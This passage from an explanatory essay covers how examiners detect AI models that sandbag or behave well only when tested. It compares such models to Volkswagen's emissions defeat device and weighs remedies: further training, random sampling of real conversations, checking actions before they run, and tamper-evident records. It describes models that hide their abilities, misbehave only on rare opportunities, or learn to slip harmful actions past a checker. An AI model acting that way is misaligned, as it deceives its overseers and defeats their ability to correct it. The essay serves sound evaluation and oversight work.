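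Examiners can counter deliberate underperformance by an AI model by training it further, a remedy psychologists don't have with people. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute staged a contest in which one team trained five models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions, and another team tried to identify the underperforming ones but couldn't do so reliably. A little further training, even on a single correct example, restored those models to their full ability. It sometimes raised the scores of the honest models too, so a rise didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This doesn't matter to an examiner who only needs to know what a model can do.

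Developers may also gain from a low score. A company whose model appears able to help with weapons research may have to delay its release or pay for expensive safeguards, so it has little reason to look for the instructions or further training that would bring out the model's full ability. An outside examiner who can train the model doesn't have to rely on the company to do this.

### Skill, behaviour and ordinary use

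It is hard for a model to fake a high score on a test of skill, because a model that writes a valid proof must be able to write one. But a model that knows from a published standard what good behaviour looks like can pass a test of behaviour by behaving well only until the test ends. If it refuses to help with a crime during the test, we learn that it can refuse, but the result doesn't show whether it will keep refusing afterwards.

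Volkswagen exploited this difference for years. American regulators tested cars' emissions on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. The company's software recognised the test from clues such as the steering wheel staying still, and switched the emission controls to full strength. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put measuring equipment in two Volkswagen diesels and drove them on ordinary roads. They found nitrogen oxide emissions between 5 and 35 times the legal limit. They could discover this without a secret standard because they measured the cars in normal use.

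A developer can do something similar by recording a model's ordinary conversations and later examining a random sample. The developer can announce the sample size and the standard it will apply. As with a surprise hygiene inspection, the timing gives no warning. The model can't tell while answering whether a conversation will be examined, so even a model that can recognize tests can't behave well only in the sampled conversations.

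Random sampling works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. If a model does something dangerous once in 100,000 conversations, an examiner needs about 300,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing even one case. Nobody can read that many, so another model has to screen them. If it wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, it will produce about 300 false alarms, when only about three real cases are expected. A model could also misbehave only when it gets a rare opportunity, such as access to the system that stores its own code.

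Sampling also finds faults only after they have occurred. This may be acceptable when a model gives bad tax advice, but not when one action could do irreversible damage. A developer can instead check every action before the model takes it, which is slower and more expensive. This works only if the checker recognises harmful actions, and a model trained against the checker may learn to produce harmful actions that it accepts.

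Developers can get an earlier warning by having a new model write the next reply in past conversations with users before the model is released. OpenAI described this method in December 2025. Because the conversations are real, they contain few of the clues that reveal an invented test. The method is harder to use when the model has to operate a computer over many steps, because the developer must imitate websites and files that may have changed since, and the imitation can introduce new clues.

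Outsiders who rely on such samples have to trust the developer not to choose flattering ones. The developer could make it easier to trust the samples by publishing a digital fingerprint of each day's records, so that any later change could be detected. It could then pick the sample using a random number that someone else generates in public. But the developer could still leave conversations out of the records before making the fingerprint, so an outside inspector would need access to the systems that record them.
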